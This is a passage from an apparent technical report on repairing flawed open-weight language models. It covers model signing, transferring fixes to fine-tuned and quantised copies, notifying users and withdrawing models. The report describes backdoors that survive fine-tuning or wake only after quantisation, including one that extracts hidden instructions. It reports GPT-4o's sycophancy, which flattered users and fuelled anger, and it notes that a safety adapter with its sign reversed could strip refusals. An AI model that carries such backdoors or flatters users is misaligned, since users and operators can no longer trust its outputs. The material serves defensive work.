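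The evidence on whether social bias carries over to fine-tuned models is mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. This training reduced bias somewhat, but for Mistral and Falcon the biases before and after had a correlation above 0.98, so the pattern of bias hardly changed. Of the earlier studies that *From Global to Local* (2025) reviews, one found that bias from the original training had no effect on the fine-tuned model, and another found an effect only when the fine-tuning data was scarce or biased.

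Backdoors can survive fine-tuning too, but some fade much faster than others. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common types lost 50–70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of training on clean data, while one designed to last kept more than 99%. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that made a model reveal its hidden instructions still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a fine-tuned clean model, so an ordinary performance check would not have flagged it.

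*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) adds that how quickly a backdoor fades depends on how the attacker introduced it. Two backdoors that both work almost perfectly at first can fade at different rates. A searcher therefore can't assume a model is safe after a certain amount of further training.

Someone therefore has to test each derivative. The tester runs the inputs from the original report on both the parent and the derivative, using the derivative's own chat template and usual settings. If the flaw is a backdoor, the inputs must include the trigger, and the tester must run them more than once. A backdoor that works 40% of the time has a 60% chance of being missed in one attempt, but only a 0.6% chance of being missed in ten independent attempts.

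Testing hundreds of derivatives takes time, so the searcher will usually begin with the most widely used ones. The rest can stay listed as "unknown" in the meantime, so their owners know the models descend from a flawed one and can run the test themselves.

### Signed models and component lists

Better records would make the next search easier. A developer can sign a model by calculating the hashes of its files and using a private cryptographic key to produce a signature from them. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the model and whether its files have changed since. A signature isn't evidence of quality, because a developer can sign a model with a backdoor as easily as a safe one.

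The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with more than 40 partners, published guidance on signing AI models in November 2025. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes three stages. Organisations first sign individual models, then link the signatures so that a fine-tune's record points to its parent's signed record, and finally add structured statements about the model and rules for checking them. The second stage would help most with finding derivatives, because a searcher could follow signed links instead of relying on a tag that anyone can leave out or enter wrongly.

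An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system, including its models, datasets and the relationships between them. If a company had such a list for each product, with the repository, revision and hash of every model, it could compare the lists with a notice about a flaw and find affected products in minutes. SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for listing software components, have extensions for AI bills of materials. Nguyen and colleagues recommend combining the lists with machine-readable records of flaws in models, so that a warning about a parent model could also reach its derivatives.

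A component list is only as complete and accurate as the information people put into it. Jewitt and colleagues point out that the standards assume this information exists, but their audit of licences gives reason to doubt that. Among models labelled with one of three common permissive licences, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Of the applications that used a model with complete licence information, only 5.75% kept the required notice. Developers who drop a notice the licence requires may well also drop optional information about a model's ancestors.

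Standards are available, but there is less evidence that people use them. The Coalition's announcement lists Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among its partners but gives no figures for how many models are signed. Nguyen and colleagues found no hash check or verification of origin in any of the recurring patterns in their sample of code from 817 repositories. They describe AI bills of materials as still at an early stage as a way to record security and origin. But their sample consisted of projects that used flagged models, so it may leave out more careful developers.

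These tools can recover only part of the record for models already in circulation. A developer can sign old revisions or publish their hashes so people can identify exact copies they downloaded years ago. This won't reveal who has those copies or which unsigned fine-tunes came from them. Owners of fine-tunes can add the parent to their records later if they remember which model and revision they used. If they don't, a statistical test can suggest a likely parent, although it may not distinguish between two revisions with very similar weights.

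## Applying a repair to fine-tuned and quantised copies

When a developer publishes corrected weights, anyone running an exact copy can replace the old files, but the owner of a fine-tuned copy would lose their added training by doing so. Quantising the corrected weights can also undo the repair, because its changes may be so small that they disappear when the weights are stored with fewer bits.

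### The owner's four options

Suppose an insurance company has fine-tuned an open-weight model to answer customers' questions, and the developer later repairs a flaw in the original. The company can repeat its fine-tuning on the repaired original, add the repair's weight changes to its existing model, attach a separate safety adapter, or leave its model unchanged.

| Option | Data | Computing | What to test |
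|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base | The original training examples and settings | A full training run | The flaw, the model's own task and its general safety |
| Transfer the difference | None | One subtraction and one addition per weight | The same |
| Attach a safety adapter | None, if someone has already made one for that base | Very little | The flaw, the model's own task, and harmless prompts it might now refuse |
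| Do nothing | None | None | The inputs from the original report, to see whether the copy has the flaw |

Repeating the fine-tuning on the repaired model is the most familiar method, but it takes a lot of computing and some owners no longer have the data. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), teaching Llama 3.0 8B a single language took about 15,000 examples and 30,000 training steps on four data-centre graphics processors. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training even when the new data is harmless, so the second run can undo the repair and the owner has to test for the flaw again.

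Without the tests, an owner can't know whether a fine-tuned copy still has the flaw. Doing nothing makes sense if the tests show that the flaw is gone, or if it can't cause harm in the product.

### Transferring the difference

The second option uses this formula:

new fine-tune = old fine-tune + (corrected base − old base)

The part in brackets is the repair. Suppose one weight is 0.40 in the old base, 0.34 in the corrected base and 0.47 in the fine-tune. The repair lowered the weight by 0.06, so its new value in the fine-tune is 0.47 − 0.06 = 0.41. A program repeats this for every weight. It can work through the files one tensor at a time, without a graphics processor.

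The idea comes from task arithmetic. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022) defines a task vector as a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of its base model. Adding a task vector to a model can give it a new behaviour, and subtracting one can weaken a behaviour. The paper also compares task vectors with random changes of the same size in each layer, which helps to show whether the direction of a change matters or only its size. A repair to a base model is also a task vector, and the formula adds it to a fine-tuned model that already contains one from its fine-tuning.

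Both base models and the fine-tune must have the same architecture, since otherwise some weights have no counterpart to subtract. Weights in the same position must also serve the same function. If a developer trains a network twice from different random starting points, the unit that responds to French text might be number 12 in one copy and number 300 in the other, so subtracting one copy from the other would pair unrelated weights. Further training on the old base keeps the units in place, so the formula suits repairs made that way but not those made by retraining the model from scratch.

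Researchers have proposed two methods for getting around this limit. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, reorder the units so that a fine-tune's changes fit a retrained base, without data or further training. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) instead uses gradients calculated on the new base to decide which changes to keep.

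Even when the weights match, the repair and the fine-tuning may change them in opposite directions. In the example above, the repair lowered the weight from 0.40 to 0.34, but the fine-tuning had raised it by 0.07, so it ends up at 0.41, slightly above its value in the flawed base. One weight has very little effect, but the flaw may remain in the new fine-tune if the same thing happens across the weights that matter for it. The two changes can also interfere when they affect different weights, because later layers work on the output of earlier ones.

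### Tests between model versions

Lin and colleagues tested the transfer on successive versions of open-weight models. They took the difference in weights between the Llama 3.0 8B base and its instruction-following version and added it to the Llama 3.1 base. This is the same sum as in the formula, in a different order. The new model scored 83% on an instruction-following test, compared with 36% for the 3.1 base and 81% for Meta's instruction-following version of 3.1.

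Other skills transferred less well. On difficult mathematics problems, the score rose from 19% to 30%, while Meta's version reached 50%. Results also varied between languages. Transferring Turkish training from Llama 3.0 to the instruction-following version of 3.1 raised the score on a Turkish knowledge test from 28% to 43%, but for Sinhala the score fell from 33.0% to 32.3%.

A second experiment shows that a transfer can fail badly. Lin and colleagues took five snapshots of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its original training, which had a long first stage on general web text and a short second stage on selected data. They fine-tuned each snapshot on the same mathematics examples, then applied the resulting changes to the others. The table gives the final snapshot's scores on school mathematics problems.

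| Fine-tuning changes added to the final snapshot | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From the middle of the first stage | 17.3% |
| From the end of the first stage | 70.3% |
| From the middle of the second stage | 77.1% |
| Fine-tuned directly, without a transfer | 75.5% |

Changes from a nearby snapshot worked slightly better than direct fine-tuning, whereas changes from a distant one ruined a skill the model already had. Further fine-tuning reversed the damage, raising even the model that had scored 17.3% to 78.7%. An owner who still has the training data can therefore transfer the changes first and then train briefly. In these experiments, that usually took fewer steps than starting from the plain base and led to a higher score.

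Most repairs probably change the weights less than a new model version does, which should make the transfer easier. Lin and colleagues measured whether the fine-tune's skills survived the transfer, but the owner of a repaired fine-tune also has to check that the flaw is gone, which can't be judged from a mathematics score.

### Adapters and merged models

An adapter's owner has less work to do because the adapter already contains only the difference between the fine-tune and its base. Attaching it to the corrected base gives the same result as the formula. The adapter does not need retraining as long as the architecture is unchanged.

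An adapter loaded onto the repaired base still needs a full test, because it was trained with the old weights, including those the developer has since changed. The software may load it without warning even if the two no longer work well together. Someone who merged the adapter into the base and deleted the separate file can use the transfer formula instead, if they know which revision of the base they used.

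A merged model may inherit flaws from more than one parent. Suppose someone has averaged the weights of two fine-tunes of the same base. If the flaw came from the base, both fine-tunes contain it, and the owner should add the whole repair. If only one fine-tune introduced the flaw, the owner should add half of that fine-tune's repair, which in the earlier example would lower the weight by 0.03 instead of 0.06.

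This works only for merges that add or average weights in known proportions. Some merging methods also discard small changes or resolve conflicts between the parent models, and the owner would then have to correct each parent and repeat the merge. If the record of how the models were merged is lost, the owner may have no reliable way to work out how much of the repair to add.

### One safety adapter for many fine-tunes

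The third option uses a separate patch instead of the developer's repair. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) made one small patch for each base model and attached it to that model's fine-tunes to try to restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened.

Han and Takahashi began with Hugging Face models of one to two billion parameters and picked four with many derivatives. These four had about 2,700 tagged derivatives, which a keyword filter reduced to about 1,300. A language model checked whether each model card described the task, training method, data and safety. Han and Takahashi then read the best-documented cards and chose a varied selection, including some models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. The main study covers 12 derivatives and related models from two families, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Poorly documented models, which are common on Hugging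 Face, had little chance of selection.

The patch works as follows:

1. Run the original instruction-following model on harmful and harmless prompts, and record its internal state at the end of each prompt.
2. In each layer, subtract the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is the safety direction v.
3. For each weight matrix W that writes a layer's results into the model's running calculation, compute ΔW = λv(vᵀW). In the original model, this change makes the part of the output that points along v stronger by the fraction λ. The smaller models used λ = 0.2, or 20%.
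4. Save these changes as an adapter and add it to any fine-tune of the same base.

Finding the directions for a small model took one to two minutes on a single graphics processor. Han and Takahashi compared each fine-tune with and without the patch on 15 public benchmarks. They also tried the patch on a few larger models with λ = 0.4. The table gives the average change in score, in points out of 100, where higher scores are better.

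| Base model | Fine-tunes | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless prompts | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

On the Llama 1B fine-tunes, the patch more than made up for the safety lost in fine-tuning, but it also caused more refusals of harmless prompts. In the 27B models, these refusals and a loss of general ability together slightly outweighed the gains. The good overall results are therefore limited to small models. Side effects on general ability are also hard to detect in those models, because the original Llama 1B scored only 16.9 on that measure.

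Three of the eight Llama 1B fine-tunes had a lower overall score with the patch, by 1.1 to 2.0 points, which is not visible in the averages. One of them improved when Han and Takahashi used ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts in step 2, so the choice of prompts matters a lot. The scoring was also noisy. The three language models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22% of them, and relying on a single judge could turn a safety gain into a loss. Differences of two or three points are therefore weak evidence.

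RESTA, an older method that adds a safety vector by task arithmetic, did about as well, with the same average gain of 2.3 points on the Llama 1B fine-tunes. It improved resistance to harmful requests less, by 5.9 points, but the models answered slightly more harmless prompts than before.

Han and Takahashi designed the patch to counter a general loss of refusals. They did not test it against backdoors or against attackers who adapt their prompts to it, so it can't replace a repair for a specific flaw. They also warn that reversing the sign of the patch could weaken a model's refusals, which is a reason to be careful about publishing it.

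### Why quantised copies need rebuilding

A quantised file approximates each weight with a small whole number that marks a step on a scale. Most repairs are too fine to add to such coarse values, so the uploader has to download the corrected 16-bit weights and quantise them. If the quantised copy comes from a fine-tune, somebody must repair the fine-tune first.

Even a freshly quantised copy may lack the repair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give a simple rounding rule:

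Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Here w is a weight, N is the number of bits, and Δ is the distance between two steps. The scale depends on the largest weight in the group. If that weight is 1.0, the steps are 0.125 apart at 4 bits and about 0.008 apart at 8 bits. Applied to the invented weights from earlier, the rule gives these values:

| | Exact weight | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
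| Old base | 0.40 | 0.398 | 0.375 |
| Corrected base | 0.34 | 0.344 | 0.375 |
| Old fine-tune | 0.47 | 0.469 | 0.500 |
| New fine-tune | 0.41 | 0.406 | 0.375 |

At 4 bits, this weight has the same value in the old and corrected base models, so rounding has removed the repair. In the fine-tune, the same repair happens to move the weight across the boundary between two steps, and rounding increases the change from 0.06 to 0.125.

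If weights are spread evenly between the steps, the share that still differ after rounding is roughly the size of the change divided by Δ. For a change of 0.06 at 4 bits, that is about half. Many repairs make much smaller changes. A change of 0.001 would alter fewer than 1% of the rounded weights at 4 bits, but about 13% at 8 bits. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) calls the share of rounded weights that differ the "bin-change fraction", and an owner could calculate it before uploading a new file. A low value suggests that rounding may have undone the repair, but only a test of the model's behaviour can show whether the flaw is back.

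### Forgotten text that comes back

Zhang and colleagues found that quantising a model can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. They took models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, applied unlearning to some of that text, and then quantised the models. With unlearning methods that also protect a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantising and 83% after 4-bit quantising.

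In one case, a model's ability to continue passages from Harry Potter word for word rose from 13% of the original model's score to 89% of the quantised original's score. Quantisation had made the original worse at reciting the books, but measured against the unquantised original, the score still rose from 13% to 76%.

At 8 bits, the models behaved much as they had before quantising. The more sophisticated 4-bit methods GPTQ and AWQ did no better than simple rounding. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 4-bit results to the small changes that unlearning makes to a model's weights. Developers typically use a very low learning rate, which keeps each training step small, and add a second training term to preserve the model's other abilities. Both measures keep many weights so close to their old values that rounding erases the difference.

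Retraining a model without the unwanted text takes far more compute than making an existing model forget it, but quantising the retrained model can't bring the text back. In the Harry Potter test, the comparison model, which had never trained on the text to be forgotten, scored 14.3 on reciting it before 4-bit quantising and 13.6 afterwards.

### Repairs that survive rounding

One remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the model most closely connected to the unwanted text. In the Harry Potter case, it cut the 4-bit model's recitation score from 75.6 to 16.4, but the model's score on related knowledge it was meant to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With another unlearning method, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35% to 0.2% even before quantising. Zhang and colleagues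 acknowledge that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that simulates rounding of the most sensitive weights while the model is learning to forget, so that training favours solutions that still work after small disturbances. On the news articles, one version of the method reduced the 4-bit model's recitation score from 33.8 to 22.2. SURE scored slightly better, at 19.3, but kept less of the knowledge the model was meant to retain.

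Other researchers now include quantising in their tests. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that quantising a model to 4 bits after applying its method raised the recitation score on the news articles from 1.1 to 5.8. The knowledge score rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8, so some of the forgotten material still came back. *QUAIL* (2026) proposes a training objective meant to push the changes past the rounding boundaries.

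Quantising can also weaken the safety of a model that has not been repaired. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before quantising. After 4-bit quantising with one of three methods that involve some training, it complied with 17% to 42%, even though the training data was harmless.

One remedy repairs the quantised copy directly. The original and the quantised model answer the same prompts, and training teaches the quantised model to prefer the original's answers. The method changes only the weights that matter most for safety and stores the changes in the same low-bit format as the rest of the model. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 42% to 1.8% after 1.2 hours on a graphics processor. Updating fewer weights was faster but less effective, and compliance was still 14% when only a fifth were updated.

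Q-resafe restores safety that quantising has removed, so it does not by itself pass on a developer's repair. An uploader could perhaps use it to do so by taking the corrected model as the source of good answers, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not test this. The uploader would also need enough memory to run the unquantised model, and people who use quantised copies often lack it.

Whatever method they choose, uploaders should run the tests on the quantised file they plan to publish. Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite attacks in which a backdoor stays dormant in the full-precision model and becomes active only after the model is quantised. Tests on the 16-bit weights would miss such a backdoor.

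## Delivering a repair and notifying users

Once the corrected files have passed their tests, they still have to reach the people running the flawed ones. With an open-weight model, each owner of a copy has to learn about the new files and install them.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update shows how quickly an operator can act. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates:

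- On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT. It finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the service gives the model, to reduce the worst effects.
- On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

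The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first. On 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users would get it later that day. None of these users had to install anything or know about the flaw.

OpenAI had delivered the flaw to all of them within two days through the same central control. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

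OpenAI also admits that it told users too little. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes contained few details. After the rollback it published a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then the longer account on 2 May. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future and to explain each update's known limitations.

### What happens after a developer corrects a repository

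The developer of an open-weight model can upload corrected files to the main branch of its Hugging Face repository. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the hub's Python library downloads the latest revision of that branch by default. Users can instead choose another branch, a tag (a named version) or a commit hash (the long string that identifies one exact revision). Choosing a fixed revision is called pinning.

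The library saves what it downloads in a cache on the user's disk. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the library checks the hub for a newer file each time a program calls the download function. A program that follows the main branch should therefore get the correction the next time it loads the model. A server that already has the old weights in memory will keep using them until someone restarts it. Even a restart may not help if the connection is poor, because the library uses the cached files when the hub doesn't respond within ten seconds.

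Users can also switch the check off by setting the library to offline mode. *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, a forum thread, describes how vLLM, a program for running language models, can then load a cached model by its usual repository name without contacting the hub. The command that starts the model therefore looks the same whether the files are a day or a year old. An administrator can see which revisions are stored by looking in the cache, where each revision's folder is named after its commit hash.

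Container images differ in when they download the model. *Hermetic Docker images with Hugging Face machine learning models* explains how to download it while building the image and then block later downloads. It recommends this because programs that fetch models at start-up can fail when Hugging Face is down, as it once was for several hours. An image built this way keeps the flaw until someone builds a new one. For the Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalogue of models for Dell's customers, Hugging Face also offers images that download the weights when the container starts. These can pick up a correction at the next restart unless someone has pinned the old revision.

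Some companies download models through their own server. Pulp Project's *HF CLI integration* describes how to point Hugging Face's tools at such a server, which can supply its saved models even when the Hugging Face hub is unavailable. A correction reaches the company's machines only after the server has the new files. Cloud providers may also keep copies. Exoscale's *Deploy gated model* explains that Exoscale reads the Hugging Face repository when a customer imports a model, then runs its own stored copy. The customer presumably has to import the model again to get a correction.

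A program that follows the main branch of somebody else's GGUF repository will keep getting the flawed weights until that uploader replaces them.

### Why pinning both protects users and preserves flaws

As Nguyen and colleagues point out, Hugging Face recommends that developers pin models to a commit hash, but it does not require this. If an attacker takes over the model publisher's account and replaces the weights, every program that follows the main branch may download the malicious version, but programs pinned to an earlier revision will not. Pinning also protects users from well-meant changes that make a model worse for their purpose, as the GPT-4o update did.

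The protection works by ignoring new files, so it also blocks repairs. The UK AI Security Institute describes a similar trade-off for open-weight models in general. Other people can rely on these models in their own work because the provider cannot change or deprecate them, but the provider also cannot improve their safeguards when someone finds a weakness.

Following the main branch is riskier for someone who uses an adapter. If a program loads the adapter from one repository and the base model from another, a correction to the base model takes effect at the next restart. The program then runs an adapter and a base model that nobody has tested together.

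Ordinary software has tools that make pinning safer. A project can record the exact version and hash of each package, and programs such as pip-audit and Dependabot warn the owner when a published advisory covers one of them. The owner can then test the new version before changing the pin. Nguyen and colleagues found that equivalent tools for AI models are missing or immature.

For now, a company that pins a model has to do this work itself. It should check the original repository regularly, test any new revision on both the reported flaw and its own task, and then update the pin. If the pinned files can run malicious code, the company should stop loading them immediately, even if no replacement is ready.

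### Ways of telling users

A developer can use several channels to reach people who will not get the correction automatically. For each one, the table shows who is likely to see a notice and what personal information the developer needs in order to send it.

| Channel | Who is likely to see it | Does it reach people with derivatives? | Personal data the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | People who visit the model's page | Only if they look up the original model | None |
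| Repository discussion | Watchers, earlier participants and anyone the developer mentions | Owners, if the developer mentions them | Public usernames |
| Email to users of a gated model | People who requested access to the original | Owners who used the gated repository, but not their users | Names and email addresses, sometimes employers and countries |
| Security advisory | People who read advisories or use a scanner | Only if the entry covers the derivative | None |
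| Cloud marketplace | Customers who run the model there | Only if the provider knows the derivative's origin | None, because the provider contacts its own customers |
| Warning in a library | People who load a listed model | Only if the list includes the derivative | None, if the check runs on the user's computer |
| Press | People who follow the news | Only if they know which model theirs came from | None |

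A notice on the model card is easy to publish and update, but a program can download the model without showing anyone the card, and someone who set up the model a year ago has little reason to revisit its page. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem with security warnings on Hugging Face, which stay attached to the flagged model while people continue to use it in code, containers and fine-tunes.

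Opening a discussion in the repository can reach people who are not looking at the page. According to Hugging Face's *Notifications*, users get an email and a website alert by default when someone starts a discussion in a repository they watch, replies in a discussion they have joined, or mentions them. In March 2026, users who wanted to watch a repository had to watch all of that organisation's or person's repositories. By September, they could also watch a single one, which should mean fewer irrelevant alerts for someone who uses only one model.

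Uploading a correction may not trigger any alert. In *[FEEDBACK] Notifications*, an older Hugging Face thread, a staff member explained that watching a repository did not notify users of new commits (saved changes to its files). The September 2026 documentation still mentions alerts for discussions and pull requests (proposed changes) but not for commits. The developer should therefore open a discussion about the correction as well as upload it. They can also look up declared derivatives on the hub and @mention their owners, who should then get an alert even if they don't watch the original repository. These alerts don't reach the people who use the derivatives, so each owner has to pass the warning on.

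### The privacy cost of a user register

A gated model lets the developer contact users directly, because they must share their username and email address before downloading the files. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that the developer can also ask for details such as company and country. The developer can download a list of each person's name, email address and request time.

The original developer's list of users can be incomplete. Gating is off by default, and switching it on later does not reveal who downloaded the model before. Access is granted to individuals, so a company may miss the warning if the employee who requested the model has left. The list also omits anyone who got the model from an ungated mirror or a quantised copy.

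The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists gathering information about users as one way to monitor how people use such models. A developer could also use these records to send safety notices. But the records reveal who has shown an interest in a model, and possibly where that person works. An attacker who stole them before a flaw was repaired could use them to choose which companies to target. A developer who keeps records only for safety notices could reduce this risk by asking for little more than an email address and deleting it on request.

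Hugging Face also offers a more private download record as a paid extra. Its *Publisher Analytics* describes detailed logs in which irreversible hashes replace user IDs and internet addresses, so the developer can count the different hashes but cannot use them to identify or contact anyone. If Hugging Face kept the real user IDs, it could, without giving the developer any addresses, forward a safety notice to people who had downloaded the model. The notice would not reach people who downloaded the model without logging in.

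### Advisories, cloud services, libraries and news

Security advisories, such as the one for Diffusers, work best for flaws in libraries. A scanner can match an advisory about model weights only if the company's inventory records the revisions or hashes that the advisory lists.

A cloud marketplace has an advantage over the original developer because it has its customers' accounts and contact details and can often see which models they run. It can email them, or add the corrected model to its catalogue and tell them when it will replace the old one. Hugging Face gave this kind of notice on the Dell Enterprise Hub when it announced that it would replace the latest versions of older container images from the following February. However, that notice was about a routine change, and customers had to find it in the documentation.

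A library could warn people when they load a flawed model. Nguyen and colleagues found no such warning for models that scanners had already flagged. The library could download a list of flawed files' hashes and compare them with the user's files. This would also work for pinned models, and users wouldn't have to tell the developer which models they use. But machines that are permanently offline would need another way to get the list, and the warning might end up in a server log that nobody reads.

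News reports can reach people whom the developer cannot identify, including customers of products that contain the model. They work well for flaws that many people can recognise, such as ChatGPT's sudden flattery. They are less useful when one revision of a file is faulty, because a short article may leave out the details that owners need to tell whether they have that revision. Customers who don't know which model a product uses also cannot tell whether the article concerns them.

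### How many users a notice protects

A notice has to reach a user, the user has to recognise that their copy has the flaw, and then they have to update it. The share of users it protects is

C = r × k × u

where r is the share the notice reaches, k is the share of those people who recognise that they are affected, and u is the share of that smaller group who install the repair. All the numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

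| | Reached (r) | Recognise the problem (k) | Update (u) | Protected (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct users | 40% | 80% | 60% | 19.2% |
| Users of a derivative | 10% | 40% | 25% | 1.0% |

Of 10,000 direct users, 1,920 would install the repair because of the notice. Of 10,000 people using a derivative, only 100 would be protected. Fewer derivative users hear about the flaw, and some do not know which model theirs came from. In this example the derivative's owner has not made a corrected version, so its users have to apply the repair themselves or switch to another model.

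Even if more publicity brought the notice to everyone, it would protect only 48% of direct users and 10% of derivative users. The developer can protect more derivative users by helping the owners of derivatives publish corrected versions and warn their own users. Suppose 30% of derivative users rely on a version whose owner does this as effectively as the original developer, so that 19.2% of that group is protected. If the figure for the other derivative users stays at 1%, coverage among all derivative users rises to 0.3 × 19.2% + 0.7 × 1%, or about 6.5%.

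Automatic updates can make a bigger difference for direct users. Those who follow the main branch get the repair when they restart their programs, without reading anything. If 30% of direct users do this and the notice protects 19.2% of the rest, total coverage is 30% + 0.7 × 19.2%, or about 43%.

In practice, many users may update slowly, as they did after the Transformers repair.

### Why downloads are not users

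To measure coverage, the developer needs to know how many people use the model, and the hub's download figures do not show this. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files, usually the model's configuration, including requests for information about a file that do not download it. If the library's routine checks for a newer version are counted, a program that restarts every hour could add 720 "downloads" in 30 days without fetching the weights again.

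In repositories of quantised models, Hugging Face counts each GGUF file separately, so someone who copies a whole repository with 20 such files adds 20 downloads. The company assumes that most people take only one. The usual download figure covers only the previous 30 days, so it can also fall from day to day, which puzzled a researcher in *Model download statistics*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum.

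Download counts can also be misleading for ordinary software. The operator of npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages, explains in *numeric precision matters* that its counts include downloads by automated build systems, mirrors, and robots that analyze every package, so the totals are much larger than the number of people who install a package.

Download counts can also be far too low, because the hub sees only the first download when someone copies a model to many machines.

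Hugging Face's detailed logs come closer to counting people, because a developer can count each hashed user ID once. For people who are not logged in, the logs contain only hashed internet addresses, which are a less exact count because colleagues may share an address and one person may use several. The logs also list the repository but not the revision, so they do not directly show how many people have downloaded the corrected files. Pluto Security could track the repair of Transformers more closely because PyPI's records distinguish between versions.

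A developer can get some evidence of whether users have installed a repair by asking a sample of known users which revision they run. Those who reply may be more careful than the rest, so the survey will probably overstate adoption. It is still more informative than a rising download count, which may only mean that a few large users restart their servers often.

### What a useful notice contains

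OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback is a fairly good notice for a hosted model. It gives the dates and likely causes, and describes the behaviour in enough detail for users to recognise it: besides flattering people, the model could validate their doubts, fuel their anger, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. Users did not need hashes or installation instructions, because OpenAI had already replaced the model. But the company gave no advice to people who might have acted on the model's answers before the rollback.

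A notice for an open-weight model has to help people whom the developer may never meet find the flawed files and deal with them. It should start with a short description of the harm and how urgent it is. The rest should cover the following:

- The affected revisions and the first corrected one, with their full commit hashes. Hugging Face's download function does not accept the short seven-character form, so users should be able to copy the full hash from the notice. The notice should also give the hash of each affected file.
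- The derivatives that the developer knows about, each marked as affected, unaffected or not yet tested. The notice should say that the list is incomplete, so that owners of other derivatives don't assume their models are safe.
- A test for the flaw. This should include the inputs, the settings, the number of runs, and typical results from the flawed and corrected models. If publishing a backdoor's trigger would help attackers, the notice can explain how owners can request the test privately.
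- The repair. People with an exact copy need the corrected files, while owners of fine-tunes may need the change in weights as a separate download. If only the template was wrong, the notice should make clear that nobody has to download the weights again.
- What to do until the repair is in place. Depending on the flaw, this might mean adding a filter, starting the program with a different template, or taking the model out of use for certain tasks.
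- A contact address that someone checks. Owners can use it to ask for help or to report derivatives that are missing from the list.

The developer should publish the notice at a permanent address and link to it from the model card, the repository discussion and the release notes. The developer should also date each change to the notice, because a derivative listed as "not yet tested" in the first version may be listed as affected a week later.

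## Withdrawing or recalling a released model

Withdrawing a model stops its distribution. Recalling it also means trying to retrieve or disable the copies people already have. Developers and hubs do either when they have no fix, or when the harm is too serious to leave the model available while someone works on one.

Malicious uploads are the easiest case for withdrawal because they contain nothing worth repairing. Hugging Face disabled Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository that contained a password-stealing program, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The repository imitated a real OpenAI model, which people could still get from OpenAI.

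The decision to withdraw a model is harder when it has many legitimate users. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, published *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* in 2024. The paper describes a consensus among several technology companies and child safety groups that developers should withdraw any model able to produce images of child sexual abuse until they have added safeguards. If the training data contained such images, Thorn wants platforms to remove the model and its derivatives until someone rebuilds them without those images.

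Withdrawing a model over a broken chat template would make little sense, since users can replace the template in minutes and keep a working model. For more dangerous flaws, the UK AI Security Institute considers withdrawal useful even though copies remain. Ending downloads slows the model's spread, and a safer replacement gives people a reason to stop using the old version.

### Four ways to take a model out of use

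A developer that announces a model's withdrawal may have done any of the following:

| Act | Who can do it | How to check that it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the model as superseded | The repository's owner | Read the model card and see whether it names a replacement |
| Removing the repository | The owner or the hub | Try to download each known revision from the old address |
| Removing mirrors and derivatives | Each uploader, or the hub that stores the copy | Search every hub for the file hashes, the model's name and declared children |
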